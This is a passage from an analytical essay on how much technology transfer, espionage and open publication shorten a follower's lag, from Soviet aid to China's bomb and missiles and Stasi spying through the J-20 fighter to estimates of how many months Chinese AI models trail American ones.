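Anti-aircraft missiles produced the quickest results. Four sets arrived in China in November 1958 with 95 Soviet specialists. The Chinese crews finished training in April 1959, and in October they shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance plane over Beijing. Within eleven months, China was successfully using a weapon it could not have built, though it still depended on the Soviet Union for every missile it fired.

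Soviet teaching on the atomic bomb had strict limits. Each specialist could lecture only on the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb he had been responsible for, and the leadership refused to share a more advanced design. Some of the Soviet teachers in China had no instructions about what was secret. According to a 1957 Soviet report, they fell silent or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. When one missile general asked Moscow whether he could go beyond the equipment already delivered, Moscow told him not to answer Chinese questions at all. Fear kept many of these teachers from passing on their tacit knowledge.

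### How the aid ended

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union was promising to defend an ally whose plans it did not know. The two countries then quarreled over the Sidewinder, an American missile that helped the Soviets develop a weapon of their own. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of material on the R-12, a newer Soviet missile, and the quarrel contributed to his decision not to send China the bomb model.

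The model had already been in sealed railway cars for about half a year when, on 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery for fear of upsetting talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet leaders also argued that the delay would not harm China, because it would need at least two more years to produce the material for a bomb and would not need the design until then.

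The argument was self-serving but probably right. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, four and a half years after the letter. By then Chinese physicists had their own design, and they tested the bomb nine months later. Because uranium was the bottleneck, a model delivered on time would have saved them a lot of work but probably brought the test forward by only a few months.

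The withdrawal of people and equipment mattered more. Soviet specialists left in the summer of 1960, and the last of those in the nuclear industry were gone by 23 August. Most took their blueprints with them, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues. The Soviets had promised to help build 30 nuclear plants and other facilities. Nine were complete that September, and nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Shen and Xia report that Chinese engineers often had to start over.

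### What China did alone

In July 1959 Prime Minister Zhou Enlai told his nuclear officials to plan on taking eight years to build the bomb with China's own resources. They tested one just over five years later, on 16 October 1964, while the country was recovering from the worst famine in its history. The famine had overlapped with the Soviet withdrawal.

The Chinese could do it because the Soviets had already provided much of what China could not have made. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had Soviet machinery, although Moscow withheld some of the most important technology, including the barrier that separates uranium isotopes. About 260 Chinese had trained in nuclear engineering and design, and thousands more had learned on the job. According to one Chinese official, the number of nuclear physicists at the main institute rose from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years. The 6,000 must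 include technicians and other staff.

Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had shortened the Chinese programme by at least fifteen years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this claim and calls the aid a long-term hindrance, citing a Chinese study of Soviet promises that Moscow broke or kept only vaguely. The broken promises show that China received less than it expected, but not that it would have been faster without any aid. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements.

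Fifteen years is still too high an estimate. It would put the first Chinese atomic bomb in 1979, but China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic test and without Soviet help. People who could do that would not have needed until 1979 to build an atomic bomb, which is simpler.

France is a better guide because it built an enrichment plant without foreign help. It began work at Pierrelatte in 1960 and had weapons-grade uranium in 1967. China took about six years at Lanzhou, with Soviet machinery but far weaker industry than France's. If it had started in 1958 with no help and needed ten years, it would have tested a bomb in about 1969, roughly five years later than it did. The ten-year figure is a guess, and a plutonium bomb might have come a little sooner.

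Soviet aid saved China less time on missiles. China successfully launched its copy of the R-2 on 5 November 1960, ten weeks after the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left, and began production in 1962. Compared with China's 1956 estimate of how long this would take without Soviet help, the aid saved one to four years, depending on whether the comparison is with the first flight or with production. The officials who made the estimate wanted more Soviet help, so they may have made it too long.

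China designed its next missile, the DF-2, itself. It was larger than the R-2 and meant to reach Japan. On 21 March 1962 the first one went out of control soon after launch and crashed near the pad. The engineers had lengthened the body without allowing for how it would flex in flight, and the control system made the flexing worse. The R-2 drawings had given them the right dimensions for an R-2, but there was no reason for those drawings to include an explanation of why a longer missile would behave differently.

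Chinese engineers tested the parts much more thoroughly on the ground, and the DF-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964. The two years and three months between the failed first flight and this one are a fair measure of how long the loss of Soviet experts delayed the missile. The measure is inexact because the first R-7 and the first Atlas also failed, even though their designers could draw on all their countries' experts.

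Even with Soviet aid, China lagged the Soviet Union in nuclear missiles by more than ten years. The Soviet Union launched an R-5 with a live nuclear warhead in February 1956, and China did not do the same with a DF-2 until 27 October 1966. Shen and Xia date the first Chinese medium-range test to May 1963 and conclude that China had a missile for its bomb more than a year before it had the bomb. But the successful DF-2 flight came only four months before China's first nuclear test, and the first bomb was too heavy for the missile.

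## Why does the same transfer help one receiver and not another?

The Soviet Union had a usable copy of a British jet engine within 18 months of receiving the first one. China got Soviet jet engines with complete drawings and Soviet help, yet it struggled for decades to make good ones. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of the receiver from that of the technology, but a few researchers have compared many receivers of similar help. In those comparisons, the receivers that gained most either already knew the technology fairly well or had teachers on site.

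### Stolen reports in East German industry

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi secret police, kept a database of everything its informants in the West sent home. It records 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords to assign the items to industries. They then checked whether industries that received more stolen information closed more of their gap in total factor productivity with the same industries in West Germany. Total factor productivity is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

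Spies don't pick industries at random, and if the Stasi concentrated on branches that the state was building up anyway, those branches would have improved without its help. Glitz and Meyersson therefore controlled for each branch's own research and its initial gap. They also ran the analysis with only the informants already active at the start, and again using the sudden loss of certain informants as a source of chance variation. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. Finally, they looked for an effect on West Germany's productivity gap with other rich countries, where there should have been none, and found none.

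An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information, roughly the difference between a typical branch of industry and a well-supplied one, narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a summary by the American think tank ITIF, reports 7.3 points for a later version of the study.

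Glitz and Meyersson's estimate of the effect of the spying changed much more between versions. In the 2017 paper, the average productivity gap between West and East German industry in 1989 was 189 per cent, and would have been 6.3 points larger without espionage. If that means West German industry got 2.89 times as much from the same inputs, espionage raised East German productivity by only about 2 per cent. In the version published in the American Economic Review (Glitz and Meyersson 2020), the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower without espionage.

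If we assume, for illustration, growth of 2 per cent a year, the earlier estimate equals about one year of growth and the later one about seven. Either way, the gain took twenty years of spying on a huge scale, and East Germany was still far behind at the end of it.

Electronics gained far more than the average. Its productivity gap in 1989 was 416 per cent, and the 2017 paper estimates that it would have been 562 per cent without espionage, which implies that espionage raised productivity by about 28 per cent. ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020) gives 41 per cent, from another version of the paper.

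Stolen information helped most in East German industries that were already close to West German practice, and most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items. Electronics was not close in 1989, so its large gain probably came from the amount and quality of what the Stasi collected.

East Germany was unusually well placed to use what it stole. Most informants were engineers or had science degrees, and the receiving engineers could read the documents in their own language. Some firms, such as the optics maker Carl Zeiss, had a counterpart in West Germany. The Soviet Union had more trouble, and its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

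Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany's spying tended to crowd out the country's own research, which a follower needs to understand what it steals next. The historian Kristie Macrakis had earlier called the Stasi's technical espionage a failure, partly because secrecy is bad for science. The productivity figures are evidence against her judgment, but they depend on a planned economy's statistics. They also measure average productivity in ordinary industry, which doesn't show when a particular weapon would have been ready.

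### Soviet machines with and without Soviet teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build whole industries for China under a programme called the 156 Projects. Each steel plant was due to receive modern Soviet machinery and a visit from Soviet experts, who would train its engineers, supervisors and technicians. In July 1960 Moscow recalled the experts and stopped the deliveries. By then 98 of the 304 steel plants had received both the machinery and the training, 91 had received only the machinery, and 115 had received neither and were running on old Chinese equipment. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows all 304 plants from 1949 to 2000, using the Steel Association's annual reports.

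Comparing the plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan is useful because much of the difference between them was due to chance. All three were meant to be copies of the same Soviet works in Volgograd. The Soviets shipped the furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The Soviet experts left for China late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and had trained only the workers at Baotou by the time Moscow called them home.

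Clark, a steel specialist, visited the Chinese steel plants in the early 1960s. Baotou was making high-quality steel with systematic quality control. Tangshan had the same kind of furnace, but its workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan looked brand new from a distance but was full of 1930s-style equipment.

Among the 304 plants, those that received only machinery did better than those that received nothing for about six years. Their advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. The plants that also received training were about 20 per cent ahead of the machinery-only plants after 20 years, and about 50 per cent ahead after 40. They developed new processes and replaced the Soviet machines when these became obsolete, at a time when China could buy almost nothing from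 abroad.

Managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate their output, but Giorcelli and Li argue that the Steel Association's reports were fairly reliable because industry peers verified them and customers could check deliveries. A more serious problem is that the study can't isolate the effect of training, because no plant got teachers without machines. The study also measures performance over decades, while a government that only wants to build one weapon quickly might be satisfied with six good years from machines its workers don't fully understand.

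### Help with the bomb

Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about how much outside help speeds up the work. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive nuclear assistance", meaning help with bomb design, weapons-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Alexander Montgomery argued in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that nuclear assistance can slow a programme down.

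Both could be right, since a country can be more likely to succeed in the end and still take longer. The effect of help is also hard to separate from the reasons for getting it. Governments that want a bomb badly look hardest for foreign help and might have succeeded without it, which would make the help look more useful than it was. But the countries that need help most are often the least able to build a bomb, so they could be slow even if the help saved them time.

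Libya and Iran both bought from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Libya acquired a bomb design and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. When it gave up its programme in 2003, it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had enriched no uranium. Iran started with the network's designs and parts in 1987, trained its own engineers, learned to make the machines, and was enriching uranium by 2006. Iran's progress shows that people with enough skill and patience could use the designs, but reaching enrichment still took 19 years. Neither case shows how long the country would have taken without the network.

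MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, largely from interviews with American weapon designers, that a bomb design can partly disappear when its designers retire. The designers said they relied on judgement, built up over years of tests, to decide when to trust a calculation. They had an interest in seeming hard to replace, but the United States has since had the kind of difficulty that MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted. In the 1990s and in 2005, Americans repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material they needed to refurbish old warheads. They had kept few records of how it was made, and nearly everyone who knew had retired or left. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

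Fogbank is good evidence that a missing skill can delay a weapon for years. It is weaker evidence about first bombs, because the early Soviet, British and Chinese programmes were waiting for plutonium or enriched uranium.

### The argument from complexity

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying weapons saves less time than it did a century ago. Imitation is faster than invention only if a follower can build up the necessary skills and industry fairly easily and get the leader's know-how before the weapon is out of date. The Gillis think both have become much harder because weapons are much more complex.

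A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of pairs of parts that could interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of parts, from about 125,000 pairs among 500 parts to 45 billion among 300,000. Nearly all these pairs are harmless, but engineers have to find the ones that aren't. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

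Small errors also matter more. On a stealth aircraft, which is shaped and coated to reflect very little radar energy, three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its stealth. Few civilian factories work to such standards. During the First World War, a car maker such as Rolls-Royce could produce an excellent aircraft engine within a year, but a car maker couldn't do that today.

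Finally, the knowledge is spread over too many people for one spy or defector to pass it all on. Klaus Fuchs could describe a whole atomic bomb to Moscow, but any one of the more than 6,000 engineers who have worked on the F-35 could describe only a small part of the aircraft.

### The Dreadnought and the J-20

The Gillis test their argument on two rising powers, one of them Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with turbines and far more heavy guns than any earlier one, which made every other battleship obsolete. Germany matched it in three to five years, although it had little access to British know-how and its navy had ignored intelligence about the ship for years.

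By 1910 or 1911 German firms were building turbines as good as the British ones. Six inches of armor from the German steelmaker Krupp gave about as much protection as eight inches from a British company. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent.

China got much more foreign help with its stealth fighter, the J-20. Its hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers from Western companies, and assembled Russian fighters under licence.

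The J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. China had worked on it for about 20 years, roughly as long as the Americans spent on the F-22, and the Gillis judged it inferior in stealth, engines and software. It was also only a little cheaper. They estimate that a J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, though it is 16 to 30 per cent on their own figures.

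The stolen designs may have saved China a lot of time even though its lag was long. When China began work on its stealth fighter, the only combat aircraft it had experience producing were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It still developed the fighter in the time the world's most experienced aircraft industry had taken, and that may well have required a lot of help. The Gillis don't estimate how long China would have needed alone.

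The dates are also uncertain. Curriden (2023) warned in testimony to a US congressional commission that it is hard to establish from public sources when Chinese programmes start and finish.

Another weakness of the comparison with the Dreadnought is that the cases differ in the receiver as well as in the complexity of the weapon. Germany was new to building modern battleships, but it had Krupp's steel and a superior chemical industry. China in the 1990s had no comparable industry.

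Military affairs specialist Robert Farley pointed out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the Dreadnought rearranged existing technologies, while stealth depended on cutting-edge research. He thinks precision-guided munitions are a better modern match for the battleship because they also combine existing technologies. China seems to have mastered these munitions better than stealth.

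### Chinese engines and stolen data

The Soviet Union and, decades later, China both had access to foreign jet engines. In 1947, trouble with the alloy for a British engine's blades held the Soviets up for months. China had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s and later bought Russian engines. It has worked on low-bypass turbofans, the type used in modern fighters, since the 1980s, and between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion on an engine for its own combat aircraft. The engine meant for the J-20 fighter exploded on the ground in 2015. According to an anonymous source, engineers still hadn't found the main cause in 2018.

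China had a licence to build an older Russian fighter, the Su-27, and Russian experts had trained Chinese workers. Even so, the Chinese engines for its copy of the aircraft at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian original.

Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, quotes Mauro Gilli on why stolen designs are not enough. They may be out of date or leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together. An engine can fail because of impurities in a blade's cast metal or a slight variation in the width of a cooling hole. A drawing can give the right width without explaining how to drill thousands of holes to that width.

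This is a strong case that data theft can't replace experience in making engines, but the 50 terabytes may still have helped with other parts of the aircraft. Knowing which shapes the Americans had chosen could have spared Chinese designers many failed experiments, though there is no public record of how they used the data.

Political scientists have objected to the Gillis' argument, saying that a government with enough determination will succeed. Mauro Gilli replied that some production skills take a very long time to learn, however determined the government is. The engine programme supports his point about time, but it also shows that determination matters, since few governments would have kept paying for so long.

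### How far China has narrowed the gap

China has since dealt with some of the problems the Gillis described. In 2018 three of the four J-20s at its main air show flew with Russian engines, but by the 2021 show J-20s were flying with Chinese ones. China's first carrier fighter, the J-15, had to take off from a ramp with half its fuel or only four missiles. In September 2025 China released film of a heavier-duty J-15 and a new stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off by electromagnetic catapult from a new aircraft carrier. Two new types of tailless combat aircraft had appeared over Chinese cities in December 2024.

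Combat has also provided some evidence. In May 2025 Pakistan used J-10 fighters and long-range missiles from China against India. It claimed to have shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losing some but did not say how many. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* quotes a Pakistani officer on the battle and argues that China has caught up with the West and even passed it.

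That is a lot to conclude from one clash, especially since the J-10 is not a stealth aircraft and missiles were already one of China's strengths. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to Congress's commission on China (USCC), named missiles as one of the few fields in which Chinese applied research was good enough to build modern weapons.

The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) reports a Chinese research team's account of how the state runs projects that need decades of funding and dozens of institutes, such as satellite navigation. This is relevant to the Gillis' claim that modern know-how belongs to organisations, because China may have become good at building such organisations. But the team was describing its own country's system, and showing that China is ahead, as the headline claims, would require comparing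 the weapons.

Little is publicly known about the radar, software or engine life of China's recent aircraft, which the Gillis thought hardest to copy. China has plainly narrowed the gap in what it can build. It has probably narrowed the gap in performance too, though outsiders can't say by how much. The Gillis' forecast that China would not erode American superiority "any time soon" looks too confident, but their claim that copying is slow has held up better, since China needed three or four decades to make a dependable fighter engine.

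The 2014 testimony credits better Chinese weapons to improved production skills combined with access to foreign technology, and says foreign investment had been the largest source of technology transfer. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), a report by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, says China made considerable progress in modernising its armed forces over two decades. It also notes that Beijing has publicised its goal of matching the US military's technology in the near future.

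The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reports Farley's observation that China trails the United States in stealth but leads every other country. Britain, France and Germany have long experience of building fighters, but none has yet put its own stealth fighter into service. They had less reason to hurry, because they could buy the American F-35 or do without stealth fighters. Still, the stolen American designs probably contributed to China's lead over them.

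### When a transfer saves the most time

A skilled follower has less left to learn, so skill could either raise or lower the time a transfer saves. The East German results suggest that skill raises it, at least among industries that already function. A stolen document helped a branch near the West German level more than one far behind. This benefit must eventually shrink, since a follower that has caught up has no time left to save. Transfers probably save the most time for followers that could have done the job themselves within a few years, as Soviet physicists could in 1945.

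A follower also does better if it knows what is holding it up and can get that particular thing. In the 1970s and 1980s a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, gave the Soviets information about the very quiet propellers on American submarines. The Soviets couldn't make them because their milling machines were not accurate enough, but they had learned from the spying which tools to look for. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold them more accurate ones. Soviet submarines did become quieter, though experts dispute how much of this was due to the machines.

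Foreign teachers can provide some of the skill a follower lacks, but this takes time. The Soviet experts in China were supposed to stay about three years in each plant, and the difference they made was still growing 40 years later. A teacher who can only visit, or who is not allowed to answer questions, helps much less.

The value of a transfer also depends on how fast the leader moves on. Steel plants that received only machinery lost their advantage as the machines aged. Battleships doubled in size within about a decade of the Dreadnought, from 15,000 to 30,000 tons, but German yards kept pace because they could design their own improvements. The F-22 has been easier to catch up with because the United States stopped building it in 2011. Even so, the US Air Force calculated in 2017 that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of what it had paid for the whole fleet.

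Some weapons stay useful however far the leader advances. The atomic bomb that the Soviets copied in 1949 was a four-year-old design, and it could destroy a city as well as the original could. But a copied fighter has to beat whatever the other side is flying when it arrives, so a four-year lag can make it useless.

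## How far behind are the followers in AI today?

Most general estimates put the best Chinese AI models of 2026 four to eight months behind the best American ones. That is much shorter than the twelve years between the American stealth fighter and the Chinese one, but AI models go out of date much faster than fighters. The American company OpenAI replaced its main model four times between August 2025 and April 2026.

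Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. Estimates of how far China lags and how far open-weight models lag therefore mostly compare the same models.

### Counting the months

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI calculates how hard each benchmark is from the results of all the models, so a model can get a score without being tested on every benchmark.

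The follower's lag on a given day is the time since the leader first reached the follower's best score so far. On 25 July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March, scored 144.0, and OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, scored 146.8. American models had passed Qwen3's level between those dates, so Qwen3 was three to four months behind. Counting from Gemini's release gives four months, which matches the shortest gap that Epoch AI found between the two countries.

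The lag then grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. In mid-December 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, so by the same count China was nearly nine months behind. Epoch therefore averages the daily lag, which came to seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

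The scores are less precise than the dates. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3 ran from 141.9 to 148.4, a range that includes the scores of both Gemini and o3. Epoch also revises its scores as new results come in, and a small revision can change the lag by months. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its V3.2 model on 1 December 2025. Epoch first gave it a score of 144.6, which put China eight months behind on that date. In a 2026 table its score was 146.5, within a point of Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released in July 2025. Epoch had treated scores within a point as equal, so the revised score would put China less than five months behind.

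### The estimates for early 2026

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the leading models on average from January to May 2026. This estimate is generous to the followers, because Epoch recalculated the scores on many random samples of the test results and counted a follower as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch required the follower's score to be higher outright, the lag was six months.

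The score gap also points to a lag longer than four months. It averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's method resembles Epoch's. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

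p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimated capability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which every 200 points of capability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

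DeepSeek's own report put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks seems to explain most of the difference. V4 beat Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. But it scored lower than Opus on two private tests. It got 46 per cent to Opus's 63 on abstract puzzles, and 44 per cent to 60 on a CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language.

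Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, because the questions and others like them get into the training data. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly for this reason. V4 may also be better at mathematics than at programming. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's parent department also runs the American controls on chip exports, which a long Chinese lag might seem to justify. Even so, the private tests are better evidence than scores a company picked for itself.

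Old or easy tests can hide a gap between models, because nearly every good model gets about the same score on them. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 89.3 per cent on a general knowledge benchmark, and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On a set of real software repairs, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56 per cent and GPT-5 scored 63.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

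On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. Axios covered it under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, had placed K3 above the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking, and cost 40 per cent less.

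Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. The blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or carrying out tasks with software tools, and that none tested serious mathematics.

The blogger then calculated the lag on two indexes. K3 ranked third in the world on the index from the company Artificial Analysis, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, and was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 estimated one from the first few test results, and more results could have changed it. One of those early results was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

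scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more, because Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its tests by hand and gives 58 per cent to short programming problems and tasks with tools. That is a good reason to prefer Epoch's index for general ability. But a company that wants a model to write software might reasonably care more about the other one, and on that work K3 really was close to the frontier. Axios' headline was wrong as a claim about AI in general.

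### The wider gap reported in November

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. By late November, the same site's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the lag might reach nine months if Chinese companies lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models. The nine-month figure is a forecast, so it doesn't show that the lag had already grown.

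Tom's Hardware also reports Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap is wide for a company whose previous model ranked third in July. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the preceding weeks, which may explain part of the drop.

The article also says that Epoch found a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The figure seems to come from Barry's Epoch page *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measures only cybersecurity skill. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a gap of 4 to 7 months for an earlier GLM model, also only on cybersecurity.

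General estimates from late 2026 are close to Epoch's average lag for 2023 to 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the firm reported that Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The figure compares a DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. A gap in test scores does not measure time, and this one could mean a lag of one month or ten, depending on how long the leaders took to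 gain the last two points. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates compare models that people outside the companies can use, but the leaders often have better models that they haven't released. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Counting from the announcement makes a follower's lag look six weeks shorter than it was.

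A more extreme example in Epoch's table is o3, which has a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a release date of 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement instead of the release would add nearly four months to the lag of any model that caught up with o3, although OpenAI may have improved o3 in between.

Neither date is when the company finished training the model, which is what matters for comparing how quickly two countries can build one. If American companies spend longer on safety tests before release, as scaling01 believes, release dates understate the lag, perhaps by a month. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, but that would be hard for the smaller ones, which, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, aren't profitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money.

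### What a month is worth

The same lag in months can also mean a larger or smaller gap in capability, because the leaders don't advance at a constant speed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 4 points more on Epoch's index of model capabilities than GPT-4 had 15 months before. GPT-5 then scored 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after less than 14 months. At those speeds, a follower that stayed seven months behind would have gone from about 2 points behind to about 10.

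The opposite problem arises if the leader slows down. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower is six months, or 7 points, behind. The leader then stops improving while the follower continues at 14 points a year. After three months the gap has halved to 3.5 points, but the follower has only just reached the score the leader had six months earlier. The measured lag stays at six months until the follower draws level, then drops to zero, so someone tracking only the lag in months would not see the gap closing.

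These figures also measure the lag only for capabilities the follower has just acquired, but a government usually wants to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's newest model. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that a Chinese model would equal Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. On the same trend lines, the lag for capabilities already matched was only six months. The forecast is longer because Mythos Preview scored well above the American trend and the Chinese trend was slightly less steep. It therefore depends heavily on one exceptional model.

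A calculation like that assumes that Chinese progress will continue at the same speed whatever the Americans do. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object that some Chinese capability is homegrown and some comes from the United States. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, and we can't infer that from today's lag.

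### Why the lag has held roughly steady

The lag has varied with each release, but it averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was about six or seven in late 2026. Over that period the best American score on Epoch's index rose by more than 30 points. A follower can stay the same number of months behind only by advancing as fast as the leader did at the same stage. On scaling01's trend lines, OpenAI gained 14.3 points a year, Moonshot 13.8 and Z.ai 16.2. One would expect the Chinese companies to have been slower, because the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

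ChinaTalk says they are "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. The leader has to try many ideas to find one that works, and the follower can skip the failures. The follower can also use methods that get more out of each chip once the leader has proved them, buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, read what researchers publish, hire people who have worked for the leader, and train on the leader's outputs. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about seven months further than it is now.

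Relying on the leader's results would also explain why the lag is steady. A follower that does so speeds up when the leader does, because it has more to copy, and slows down when it gets close, because it has less. If Chinese companies had worked independently with far less computing power, the lag would probably have grown.

But there are less interesting explanations. The best Chinese score comes from whichever of half a dozen companies has had the most recent success, so it doesn't reflect the ones that fell behind. Some of the gains on public benchmarks may come from tuning models to those benchmarks. And both countries benefit from the same improvements in chips and published methods, which would keep them moving together even if neither copied the other.

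If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese companies' progress should slow whenever American companies hold back new models, because the Chinese companies would have less to learn from. If most of their progress is homegrown, it should continue and close the gap.

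## What does open publication give a follower?

Publication lets a follower learn the leader's results by reading them. After 1945, publication probably saved the Soviet Union a few months at most, since spies had already delivered much of what the Americans published. In AI, followers have matched or nearly matched two major advances four and seven months after learning of them, although the leaders had published few details.

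### The physicists' silence

Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, at the end of 1938. A neutron sets it off, so a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible if each split released more than one new neutron. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried in early 1939 to get laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing on the question and exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support him, and American groups held papers back.

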